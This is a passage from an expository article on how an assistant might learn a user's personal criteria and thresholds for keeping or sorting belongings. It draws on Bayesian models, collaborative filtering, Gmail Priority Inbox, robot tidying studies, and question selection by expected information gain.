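| 4 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
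| 16 | 0.8 | 0.34 |

If people were all much alike, *k* would be large, and the assistant would need a lot of evidence before it treated Ruth as unusual. If they differed widely, *k* would be small, and the assistant would rely on Ruth's own examples after very little evidence.

The formula relies on two assumptions that can easily fail. It assumes that people's cutoffs cluster around a single average instead of splitting into a lenient group and a strict one. It also assumes that errors are independent, so that they cancel out over many readings. Sixteen readings from the week of the move, for example, would share an error, and the assistant would end up with a precise estimate of a cutoff that Ruth no longer uses.

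### From one drawer to the next

So far, the assistant has learned about Ruth's cutoff but has taken *k* as given. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum's *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (2007) describes how a learner can learn at both levels at once, starting with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white. If they then draw a single black marble from a new bag, they can be fairly confident that the rest of that bag is black too, because they have learned from the earlier bags that each bag is all one color. Goodman called this an overhypothesis.

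People also reason this way about things other than marbles. Kemp and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, a brown-skinned, obese man. The participants concluded that most of the tribe would be brown-skinned but that a much smaller share would be obese. They explained that members of a tribe tend to be alike in color but not in weight.

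The calculation has the same form as the one for cutoffs. The expected share of black marbles in the new bag is a weighted average of the share drawn so far and the share across all bags, and the weight on the new bag is again *n*/(*n* + *k*). *k* is close to zero if every bag is uniform, so one marble is enough to predict the color of the rest, and it is large if every bag is a mixture. In a simulation, Kemp and colleagues gave their model twenty earlier bags, from which it estimated its equivalent of *k*. A comparison model with this number fixed in advance learned nothing about the new bag from the other twenty.

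Ruth's assistant can treat the things that came from one person as a bag. Suppose that in the first drawer Ruth kept everything from her grandmother and her brother and threw out everything from two old colleagues, so that she kept half the things overall. Material showed no such pattern, since she kept about half the paper, half the metal and half the china. The assistant might then estimate a *k* of 0.1 for givers and 10 for materials.

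In the next drawer, Ruth keeps a brass bell from an aunt who gave her nothing in the first drawer. The chance that she will keep the aunt's other presents is now (1/1.1) × 1 + (0.1/1.1) × 0.5, or 95 percent. If the assistant knew only that the bell was brass, the chance that she would keep another brass object would be 55 percent. The assistant knew nothing about the aunt before this drawer, but it had learned that givers matter to Ruth. Kemp and colleagues point out that a learner may acquire abstract knowledge before concrete knowledge. Here, the assistant could know that it matters who gave something well before it knows which people matter.

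Even with two levels, the assistant needs a starting point. Somebody has to decide what it expects *k* to be before it has seen any drawers and, more importantly, whether it should group things by giver at all.

### Groceries on a shelf

Engineers built working systems on similar ideas before language models became useful for such tasks. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) helped a robot put groceries away using collaborative filtering, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. It predicts what a person will like from the preferences of people who have given similar answers.

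They asked 1,284 people about pairs drawn from 22 groceries, such as flour and tea. Would you put these two on the same shelf? People could answer no, maybe or yes, which counted as 0, 0.5 and 1. Each person answered only about 30 of the 179 questions. The system filled in the rest with the formula

predicted answer = μ + *b*(pair) + *b*(user) + **s**(pair) · **t**(user).

The first term, μ, is the average answer. The second is high for pairs that most people put together, like salt and pepper, and low for pairs like candy and vinegar. The third is high for people who say yes a lot, so it works rather like a lenient cutoff. The last term multiplies each of three numbers that describe the pair by the matching number for the person, then adds the results. It can represent differences in criterion, such as whether people group things by shape or by function. No one specifies in advance what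 the three numbers mean. The system finds the values that best reproduce the known answers, with a penalty for large values that keeps a new user close to the average until there is evidence that they differ from it.

After 20 answers from a new user, the system scored 0.63 (1 is perfect) on a measure that combines how often its predictions of each answer were right with how many of the actual answers of that kind it found. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored 0.45. After 12 answers, the system predicted 65 percent of the user's remaining answers exactly, compared with 50 percent for the average. Both methods confused yes with no in under 3 percent of cases. The gain came almost entirely from fewer confusions between "maybe" and a definite answer, so it is smaller in practice if a robot has to put the flour somewhere even when the answer is "maybe".

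The system also learned which groceries serve a common purpose, without any information about what groceries are for. The pairs it treated as most similar to pasta and tomato sauce included pancakes and maple syrup, and cereal and honey. People use the foods in each pair together, even though they don't look alike.

One arrangement of shelves can't always satisfy all of a person's preferences about pairs of items. Someone may want pasta on the same shelf as rice and on the same shelf as tomato sauce, but not want rice and tomato sauce together. Abdo and colleagues tested this by asking 16 people about every pair among 11 groceries, so the system didn't have to predict any preferences, and then showing them the shelves it worked out. Only five people accepted the result unchanged. On average, people moved two items.

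The method suits groceries because an item like flour is much the same in every home, unlike a father's watch. It also needs answers from many users about the same objects. For groceries that nobody had rated, the system used the categories of online stores instead, which worked moderately well for most but gave no prediction for bread or candy.

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, objected that this approach finds regularities without explaining people's reasons. They replaced its unlabeled numbers with four criteria that a user can understand: whether a thing fits the space, whether frequently used things are easy to reach, whether things used together are kept together, and whether each thing is where most people would look for it. Sixty-three people arranged kitchens and living rooms on a screen and rated how much each criterion had guided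 them. A planning program that used weights taken from these ratings produced arrangements close to the participants' own.

*TidyBot* objects to the cost of collecting so many people's preferences. Its robot relies instead on a language model's general knowledge. It placed 91 percent of new objects correctly in 96 test scenarios that its developers wrote, though function was among the sorting criteria in only 24.

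Collin and Ayub reported in 2026 that a version of the same method got only 44 percent right on arrangements by 72 users. That version saw just one of each user's earlier arrangements, picked at random. Their own system learned from five arrangements by the same user, ignored everyone else's, and got 61 percent right. It used a language model only when its two best options were nearly tied, and would have got 59 percent without it. The language model in these tests was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Five past examples from one person therefore helped a good deal here, even without a prior from other people.

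### Important email

Priority Inbox, which Google added to Gmail in 2010, sorted email by importance. People disagree about which emails are important, much as they disagree about keepsakes. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater explain in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* that the system learned mainly from users' behavior. It counted an email as important if the user opened it, replied to it or marked it as important within a certain time.

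Each email had hundreds of features, such as how much of the sender's mail the user normally reads. Write *f*ᵢ for the features. The email's score was

*s* = Σ *f*ᵢ*g*ᵢ + Σ *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢ,

and the predicted probability that the user would act on it was 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). The weights *g*ᵢ were the same for everybody and came from all users' mail. The weights *w*ᵢ belonged to one user and recorded only how that person differed from the shared model. For a new user they added nothing, so the shared model served as the starting point. Each user also had a personal threshold, and emails that scored above it went into the important section.

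In the terms used for Ruth's box, the weights describe a person's criterion and the threshold is the cutoff. Aberdeen and colleagues measured what each contributed, using 160,000 emails whose importance users had marked by hand.

| What the system adapted to the user | Errors on marked emails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| The weights | 38% |
| The weights and the threshold | 31% |

Adapting the cutoff helped as much as adapting the criterion. The percentages look bad partly because people mostly marked an email when the system had got it wrong, so the marked emails were the hard cases. The system was right about 80 percent of the time when judged by what users did with all their mail.

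The threshold was the one thing the system couldn't learn by watching users. People varied enormously in how much mail they wanted marked as important, and this was unrelated to their behavior. Many open a lot of mail because it is interesting, but would agree that it isn't important. So when Aberdeen (2010) announced the feature, he asked users to click a button whenever an email was in the wrong section. If someone's corrections all went in the same direction, the system moved the threshold immediately.

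About 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6 percent less time reading email, and 13 percent less time on unimportant email, than colleagues who had a similar amount of email. They weren't a random sample, so people who were already quick with their email may have been more likely to use it.

### When the right rule is not a candidate

All of these methods choose among possible rules that somebody has built in. If the user's real rule isn't one of them, further examples can make the assistant more confident in a wrong rule.

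Suppose that Ruth is making a family album for her daughter and wants anything that could go in it, rather than things from her grandmother. The assistant still has only its three candidate rules, with equal priors, and Ruth keeps volunteering examples.

| Example | Assistant's favorite rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First three, all by her grandmother | from my grandmother | 89% |
| Fourth, a letter from an uncle | handwritten | 99.6% |
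| Fifth, a cousin's postcard | handwritten | 99.9% |
| Sixth, a printed wedding invitation | old paper | 100% |

The assistant moves from one wrong rule to another, growing more certain each time. At first it would save a thimble, which nobody can stick in an album, and by the end it would save the gas bills. The arithmetic is correct throughout, but a posterior only compares the candidates with one another. With enough examples, it settles on the candidate that makes those examples most probable, even if that candidate is false. If Ruth's seventh example were a pressed flower, no candidate would fit, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. Until then, the posteriors would not have shown that anything was wrong.

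A fourth candidate, "something else", could treat each of the hundred things in the desk as equally likely to be an example. Adding it would be of limited help, because after the wedding invitation "old paper" would still be favored over it by (100/40)⁶, or about 244 to 1.

A better safeguard is to check whether the examples look the way the favorite rule predicts. Only ten of the forty old papers are handwritten. If Ruth were picking old paper at random, at least five of her six examples would be handwritten only about once in 200 attempts. This check would give the assistant good reason to doubt its 100 percent, although it still wouldn't know the real rule. To find that rule, it has to consider rules based on what Ruth might plan to do with the papers, because an electricity bill and a wedding invitation may be the same age, size and color.

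## What vision and language models assume, and how examples change it

An assistant whose only rules concern grandmothers, handwriting and old paper can't work out that Ruth is making an album, but a language model might, because the text it learned from covers albums, house moves and many reasons for keeping things. Such a model is pretrained, meaning it has learned from a huge collection of text or pictures before anyone uses it. What it has learned works like a prior, but it reflects what people in general have written, which includes little about Ruth.

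### Broad categories, but little typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from the classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. A language model represents each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses.

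Shani and colleagues grouped the items' embeddings into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched people's categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Models process words in layers, and the score at each model's best layer, averaged across models, was about 0.55. Every model did better than chance, and size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger.

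One test of typicality measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT did best among the highlighted language models, at 0.38. So the embeddings grouped robins and penguins together as birds, but barely reflected that a robin is the better example. The layers that separated the categories best were generally worse at matching people's typicality ratings.

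This matters for borderline items, but the test may underestimate the models because its main typicality comparison gave each word one fixed embedding. "Celery" was equally far from "food" whether somebody was dieting or planning a feast, while people's typicality judgments can depend on such goals. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models like GPT-5 and Claude.

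### Asking the models directly

Other studies have tested what models predict or answer. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used 187 Italian categories to test whether models assigned a higher probability to the statement that an example "is a type of" its category when the example was typical than when it was untypical. A small Llama model got between 47 and 61 percent of these comparisons right, depending on how far apart the two examples were, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

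Direct questions seem to work better. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models how likely something with a given feature is to belong to a given category. Across 64 statements, individual models' answers correlated with people's average answers at between 0.34 and 0.77. These correlations can't be compared exactly with the typicality figures because the questions were different, but they suggest that models' answers can contain more information about categories than the distances between embeddings do.

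How someone asks makes a large difference. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list whatever comes to mind for abstract words like "justice", a task people had already done. They sorted the answers into four types, including sensory properties and feelings, and checked whether the words that drew many answers of one type from people also drew many of that type from the models.

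The correlation between two groups of people would have been about 0.97. The best model reached 0.38, and the three just named got between 0.26 and 0.30. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did not reliably do better. But when models were asked to rate 751 nouns on named dimensions, the best one came within about 0.1 of the human level.

People similarly recognize their own criteria in a list more easily than they recall them. If the result carries over to keepsakes, a developer would do better to ask a model how strongly a father's stopped watch is likely to remind its owner of somebody, and separately how useful it is, than to ask only what makes something a keepsake. The answers would still describe an average owner, so Ruth and Daniel would get the same ones.

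### What a profile adds

An assistant usually knows something about its user, such as a job or a few past conversations. In *VIBE-BENCH*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such information to infer preferences the user has never mentioned. They used language models to write conversations for 3,504 invented users, and set two tasks.

In the first task, the model has to write a supportive reply to a user who is upset. The conversations contain clues to the user's personality, and the reply should use a way of handling emotions that suits that personality. In the second, the model has to work out the user's occupation and judge whether the user's hobbies show the type of interests that psychologists associate with that occupation. The test set had 128 users, and the table gives averages over six models.

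| What the model had | Reply used the right approach | Judged hobbies and job correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 21% | 50% |
| All past conversations | 18% | 61% |
| Passages retrieved by similar meaning | 23% | 56% |
| A summary of the user | 24% | 62% |
| Extra training on other users' cases | 18% | 84% |

For the supportive replies, a profile made almost no difference. The gap between 21 and 24 percent is three or four users out of 128. Extra training brought the wording of the replies closer to the reference answers but didn't improve the choice of approach. When Jiang and colleagues added the user's preferred approach to the history, the trained models got every case right, so the difficulty was in connecting personality to approach.

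The benchmark doesn't measure whether a profile predicts what a real person wants, because Jiang and colleagues used published correlations to decide which approach was right for each personality. A model with a perfect score would have learned those average tendencies, but a real user might still prefer something else. Jiang and colleagues call such correlations weak priors, for use when the user has said nothing relevant, and warn against letting them override what the user says. For ordinary categories, age helped little in predicting people's criteria. One remark from Ruth about her father would probably help more with the watch than her age, job and personality combined.

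### Learning a context from pictures

Examples of the user's own sorting avoid this problem. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called OAK that learns from labeled pictures which property someone is sorting by. The paper introduces OAK with Barsalou's garage sale example, where the system is given some shoes that are for sale and should also find the hats and suitcases.

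OAK is built on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. It can therefore label a photograph by finding the word with the closest embedding. But a photograph of a child drinking in a bedroom has the same embedding whether the user wants to know what the child is doing or where the child is.

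Wang and colleagues leave CLIP itself frozen, so none of its parameters change. CLIP's picture encoder divides a photograph into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. OAK adds a few more lists, called context tokens, next to the patches. If *x* is the photograph, *z*_c the tokens for context *c*, and *f* the encoder, the new embedding is

*f*_c(*x*) = *f*([*x*, *z*_c]).

How the encoder processes each patch depends on the rest of its input, so the tokens can shift the emphasis from the child's hand to the room behind the child. Each context has its own tokens, so changing context only requires swapping them.

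Training adjusts the tokens to reduce a loss, a number that is larger when the output is worse. The first part of the loss is for clustering:

ℓ_cluster = (1 − λ) ℓ_unlabeled + λ ℓ_labeled.

The term for unlabeled photographs is small when two altered copies of one photograph get similar embeddings and different photographs get different ones. The term for labeled photographs is small when photographs with the same label get similar embeddings. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

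Clustering alone doesn't use the meanings of the labels, so the second part of the loss, ℓ_text, compares pictures with words. The system calculates a probability for each possible label from how close the picture's embedding is to the label's. ℓ_text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

Most of the photographs have no label, and some belong to categories that the user hasn't named. A language model therefore looks at the known labels, such as "drinking" and "reading", and suggests others that might belong with them. In each round of training, the system clusters the photographs, matches the clusters to the names, and treats the matched name as the correct label for every unlabeled photograph in the cluster. The total loss is

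ℓ = ℓ_cluster + λ_text ℓ_text,

where λ_text sets how much the words count.

Wang and colleagues tested OAK on photographs of people, which others had labeled by action, location and mood. The system never received the names of these three contexts. For half the categories, it got 16 labeled photographs per category, and it had to discover the other categories itself.

| System | Action | Location | Mood | All three correct |
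|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with label names from a language model | 65% | 48% | 55% | 43% |
| Clustering alone | 78% | 78% | 52% | 52% |
| OAK | 87% | 86% | 78% | 70% |

The last column covers only the 127 photographs that had labels for all three contexts, which is why clustering alone could score as well there as on mood. With so few photographs, each of its figures has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, but OAK's lead is larger than that. Maps of which parts of a picture influenced the result highlighted hands for action, faces for mood and the background for location.

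OAK did worse on computer-drawn shapes, which it had to sort by texture, color, shape and number. It got all four right for 28.5 percent of the pictures, compared with 22.6 percent for clustering alone. It was almost perfect on color and shape but got the number right less than half the time.

All of these contexts are visible in the picture, unlike the history that makes a watch a keepsake. If photographs of the watch in Ruth's box and one in a shop look identical, they get identical embeddings, whatever tokens the system has learned. The garage sale, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, has the same difficulty, because Ruth might own two similar suitcases and want to sell only one. OAK also needs more labeled pictures for a single category than there are things in her box.

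### From the crowd's answer to one person's rule

Text can include details that a photograph leaves out, as in "my father's watch". But the first attempts to use language models for tidying relied on common sense about objects in general. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) built *Housekeep*, a test in which a simulated robot tidies a house without instructions. They asked 372 people where objects belong in a tidy house and where they turn up in an untidy one, and collected ten answers for each combination of object and room. A place counted as correct if more than half of the people asked about it thought the object belonged there.

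Their robot chose places using a language model with some extra training on these answers. It correctly placed 30 percent of objects of familiar types and 23 percent of objects of unfamiliar types, though some of the failures happened because it didn't find things in the house. People agreed more about where to keep tools and stationery than about fruit, medicine and packaged food. The majority rule counts minority preferences as mistakes. If six out of ten people keep bread in a cupboard, a robot that puts it in the fridge is marked wrong, even in the home of someone who keeps it there.

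A year later, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, taught a simulated robot the preferences of an invented man, John Doe. The robot first lifted objects at random about 10,000 times. Flamingo, a model that takes pictures and text, received a sentence about his tastes and three example pictures of each of the ten objects. It then labeled the object in the last image of each attempt as something John Doe likes or hates. The robot trained on these labels to lift something he likes, or something he hates, on request.

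The robot succeeded 77 percent of the time when he liked the five foods and hated the five toys, but 64 percent of the time when he liked some of each, such as robots and carrots, and hated the rest, such as trains and pears. Chance was 50 percent. Flamingo had seen all ten objects with the right answers in both cases, so familiar categories evidently made the examples easier to use.

However, unlike Ruth's tastes, the second set was arbitrary, so there was no underlying reason that anyone could use to predict whether John Doe likes a kite. When Sumers and colleagues changed the toys' colors, Flamingo labeled them as accurately as before, but it could do that without finding a reason for the tastes.

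*TidyBot* does look for one, by summarizing a user's placements as a rule. Its developers also tested the method without each step.

| What the language model used | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense, without the user's examples | 46% |
| The user's examples, without a summary | 79% |
| The examples, summarized by the model as a rule | 91% |
| A rule written by a person | 98% |

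Test scenarios had three or four places to choose from on average, so guessing would be right roughly 30 percent of the time. Common sense did better than guessing, but the user's examples made a much larger difference. Writing the rule down helped most when the user sorted by function, such as separating winter and summer clothes, where it raised accuracy from 76 to 94 percent. Without a rule, the model tended to choose sensible places that weren't the ones the user would choose.

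Summarizing the examples as one rule can also discard useful uncertainty. If Ruth keeps her daughter's mug and the letters, the model might write "keep things that people made or wrote for Ruth". That fits both examples, but it excludes the watch. A Bayesian learner would still give some weight to "keep things from family", but a model that uses only the summary to place objects would not consider that alternative.

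The robot's camera limits the rules further. *TidyBot* takes the nouns from the rule, such as "light-colored clothing", and uses CLIP to match the object in view to one of them. CLIP correctly classified 96 percent of the objects when it chose among the rule's categories, but only 52 percent when it chose among the names of all the objects in the tests. But an image doesn't show CLIP whether a watch is "from family". Ruth's assistant would need a record of where each thing came from, and a way to tell which watch the record describes.

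### What later systems can adjust

The people in the *TidyBot* scenarios were consistent because the developers wrote the rules they followed. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 real people arrange things in fridges, pantries and cabinets and on shelves, six times each with different sets of objects. Their fridge arrangements were less consistent than arrangements that followed written rules, and differed more from person to person. For example, one person put peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions.

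Ramachandruni and Chernova's own system therefore lists several acceptable places for an object instead of one. It uses all of the person's earlier arrangements and what is already on the shelves. Collin and Ayub report that it placed 59 percent of objects correctly on these data, compared with 44 percent for the variant of *TidyBot* that saw one earlier arrangement. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lists and how much from the additional arrangements.

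These tests all required the system to put every object somewhere. Collin and Ayub also tested whether systems could leave out objects the user doesn't want in the arrangement, which is closer to deciding what is trash. The language model correctly left out 22 percent of these objects, while a small model trained only on that user's arrangements left out 56 percent. The language model was better at placing the objects that did belong, choosing the right place for 30 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for the small model.

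The difference was greatest for users who wanted very little on display and left out 72 percent of the objects. The small model got 77 percent of the decisions right for them, while the language model got 26 percent right. The language model seems to have set its cutoff for giving an object a place too low. But another language model generated these users and their arrangements, so the result needs checking with real people.

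Fashae and colleagues make the criterion something that a person can read and change. Their planning program scores an arrangement *X* as

*R*(*X*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*X*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*X*) + *w*₃*f*₃(*X*) + *w*₄*f*₄(*X*),

where each *f* measures how well the arrangement meets one of their four criteria and each *w* is how much this user cares about it. A language model supplies only *f*₄, which is whether things are where most people would expect them. The crowd's opinion, which decided everything in *Housekeep*, is now one consideration among four, and a user who doesn't care about it can set its weight to zero.

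| Method | Goal | Criterion | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant and colleagues | fixed | fixed by majority | fixed |
| Sumers and colleagues | fixed | learned from stated tastes and labeled pictures | no separate setting |
| *TidyBot* | fixed | learned as a written rule | none, since everything gets a place |
| Wang and colleagues | changes only if someone swaps the tokens | learned, if it is visible | no separate setting |
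| Ramachandruni and Chernova | may show in what is already in place | learned, with several places allowed | none, since everything gets a place |
| Collin and Ayub | may show in what is already in place | learned from past arrangements | learned in part, through what the user leaves out |
| Fashae and colleagues | fixed | set by four weights | none, since everything gets a place |

The goal column is the weakest because none of these experiments had one person sort the same objects for two different purposes. A user could state a new goal in words, and a language model could presumably use it. In the week of the move, the systems that look at what is already in place might detect that Ruth has left out the cable and the chipped mug, but by then she would have done part of the sorting herself.

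## Choosing what to ask the user

An assistant can ask questions before any sorting starts to learn about the user's goal, criterion and cutoff. But someone clearing out a box won't put up with many questions, and an assistant that asked about every object would leave the user to do all the work. The most useful answers also help the assistant sort objects it doesn't ask about.

### What one answer is worth

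Suppose Nora is clearing a cupboard, and the assistant has never met her. The assistant thinks she is equally likely to judge by ties, as Ruth does, or by use, as Daniel does. The table gives made-up probabilities that she would keep each of four things.

| Object | If she judges by ties | If she judges by use | Overall | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her aunt's letters about a loan | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
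| Her father's stopped watch | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| A chipped mug from her sister | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.15 bits |
| A worn scarf from a colleague | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The assistant learns more by asking about an item that Nora is more likely to keep under one criterion than the other. The scarf and the watch are the hardest items to predict, but she is equally likely to keep the scarf under either criterion, so her answer would settle only what happens to the scarf. The mug is a better choice than the scarf, even though the assistant can already make a decent guess about it.

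Expected information gain, the measure in the last column, is how much an answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the criterion. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use it to choose questions for language models to ask, and trace it to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the chance of a "yes" is *p*, the entropy of the answer is

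H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when *p* is one half and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain is the entropy of the answer now, minus the entropy it would have on average if the assistant already knew the criterion *h*:

EIG = H(answer) − Σ P(*h*) H(answer | *h*).

For the watch, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit now and 0.72 bits under either criterion, so the gain is 0.28 bits. For the scarf, both entropies are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

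The same calculation can also measure how much the assistant learns about Nora's criterion from her decision about one item. The assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the criterion. If Nora keeps the watch, "ties" becomes 80 percent likely, and if she throws it out, "use" becomes 80 percent likely. Either way, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain.

In Choudhury and colleagues' illustration from the game Twenty Questions, the player has to identify a famous person. Asking "Is this person European?" provides 0.80 bits of information, while asking "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" provides 0.01, because knowing who the person is would barely help the player predict the answer.

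One answer is rarely enough. If Nora keeps the watch and another object with the same chances, "ties" becomes 94 percent likely. If she keeps one and throws out the other, the probability returns to 50 percent.

### Finding a cutoff

Once the assistant knows the criterion, it needs different questions to find the cutoff. Suppose it has learned that Nora judges her things by how closely they tie her to somebody, and it can rank 15 of them that way. Her cutoff could be in any of 16 places: above everything, below everything, or between two neighboring objects. If all 16 are equally likely, the assistant should ask about the eighth object, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Each answer halves the number of possible places, so four questions are enough. Starting at the top and working down until she says no would take more than eight on average.

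The scarf may now be the best thing to ask Nora about. Her answer was hard to predict because it depends on how strict she is, which the assistant still has to find out.

Halving assumes that her answers are reliable, but people are least consistent about borderline items, and halving leads to those items. If one answer in ten were wrong, all four answers would be right only 66 percent of the time, and a mistake in the first would permanently rule out the correct half of the ranking. It is safer to lower the probability of the cutoff positions that an answer contradicts than to rule them out. Each answer then gives at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so finding the cutoff takes roughly eight questions.

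Some uncertainty isn't worth removing. If Nora's cupboard held only her aunt's letters and some empty jars that nobody would keep, the assistant could sort it without knowing her criterion. *VISTA* (2026) takes account of this in its method for inferring people's values from a few survey answers. The method chooses questions by how much they should reveal about the particular answers it has to predict, not about the person in general. It stops when the best remaining question should reveal less than a set fraction of what the best question was expected to reveal at the start.

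### Four ways of asking

So far the assistant has only asked Nora to label objects. It could also ask for a comparison, a rule or an intended use.

| Form | Example | What the answer mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Keep or throw out this phone?" | a mixture of criterion and cutoff |
| Comparison | "If you could keep only one, the letters or the phone?" | the criterion |
| Rule | "What makes something worth keeping?" | the criterion, as far as the person can describe it |
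| Intended use | "What would you use this for?" | the goal, and perhaps part of the criterion |

A label is ambiguous when the assistant knows neither the criterion nor the cutoff. If Nora throws out the watch, she may judge by use, or she may judge by ties and be strict. A comparison avoids this problem. In the item-response model, the log odds of choosing an object are α(β − θ), where β is the object's position and θ the person's cutoff. Suppose that someone choosing between objects *a* and *b* weighs one margin against the other. The log odds of picking *a* are then

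α(β_a − θ) − α(β_b − θ) = α(β_a − β_b),

and the cutoff has disappeared.

The invented numbers for Sofia show how much this can help. In the sentimental group, the letters had a position of 1 and the phone 0. In the practical group, the letters had a position of −1 and the phone 1. α was 1.5. Suppose the groups are equally likely. If the assistant knows that Sofia's cutoff is 0, asking whether she would save the letters gives an average of 0.31 bits of information about her group. If her cutoff is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the same question gives only 0.15 bits. Asking her to choose between the letters and the phone gives 0.51 bits in both cases.

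The drawback is that a comparison never reveals the cutoff. Sofia might prefer the letters to the phone and still leave both behind.

### Labels, rules and prompts in practice

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, tested labels and two ways of stating a rule. (They are not the group that built OAK.) They asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral. Each person marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers used these marks as that person's answer key. Opinions differed a good deal. On half of the comments, no more than 75 percent of participants gave the same answer.

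The participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, building a filter to remove comments they personally didn't want. With the first tool, they labeled more comments, and a simple classifier learned from the labels. With the second, they wrote rules using lists of words, such as a rule that matched a word for a politician together with an insult. With the third, they wrote prompts describing unwanted comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 applied them.

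Prompts gave the best overall results. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed comments that were unwanted. F1 combines the two into one score, and all three run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Prompts compared with labels | Prompts compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.205 | +0.232 |
| Precision | +0.074 (could be chance) | −0.023 (could be chance) |
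| F1 | +0.141 | +0.105 |
| Accuracy | no real difference | no real difference |

On average, the participants had marked 35 of their 100 comments for removal, so prompts caught about seven more unwanted comments than labels did. Since accuracy didn't change, the prompts must also have removed roughly seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Some participants considered that a fair trade for a comment section, where there is always more to read, but it would be a poor trade for a box of keepsakes, which can't be replaced.

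People found different methods easiest depending on what they wanted to express. Labeling suited preferences that were intuitive but ill-defined, prompts suited clear, general ones, and rules suited specific topics or events. If the same holds for a cupboard, labels would suit "keepsake", a prompt would suit "anything broken", and a rule would suit "anything with my ex-husband's name on it".

Labeling also caused problems for people who already knew what they wanted. One participant had a criterion in mind, calls for violence, but couldn't find comments to label that would express it. Another worried that if all the labeled comments happened to mention Texas, the system would learn to remove any comment that mentioned it.

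People struggled to refine their filters whether they used labels, rules or prompts, and precision leveled off with all three. Recall kept rising with labels and rules, but it started much lower. The prompt filters reached 95 percent of their best F1 score within five minutes and then barely improved. Participants couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish a mild insult from a serious attack. One pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let that comment through. Another never found out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best". Several ended up writing prompts that amounted to lists of words or examples.

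No method was a clear favorite. People reviewed the fewest comments when using prompts, an average of 53 compared with 133 for labels and 127 for rules, but some preferred rules because they could see what a rule would do.

The tools used different types of program as well as different forms of question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question. GPT-4 might have learned more from the labels than the simple classifier did. The labeling tool also selected the comments for which its predictions were least certain, so some of them may have been like Nora's scarf, hard to predict but not informative.

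### Language models as interviewers

These participants had to decide for themselves what to tell the system. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people instead. The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some of them, either by inventing examples for them to judge, by asking yes-or-no questions or by asking open questions. The others either wrote a description of their preferences or labeled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

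Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. People also found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and usually less demanding.

For email addresses, the written descriptions made predictions slightly worse than no information. This may have been chance, but some people had described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The only form of interview that clearly helped here was the one with invented examples, which can show people cases they wouldn't have thought of.

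Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask informative questions. Later systems calculate which questions are most informative. In the method by Choudhury and colleagues, a language model lists possible answers to the overall problem, such as famous people in Twenty Questions, and discards those that contradict what the user has already said. This step was necessary because models such as GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out. The model then proposes several questions, uses the remaining possibilities to estimate each question's expected information gain, and asks the best one. On average, this raised the success rate at Twenty Questions by 37 percentage points over letting the model choose questions without the calculation. It also improved film recommendations.

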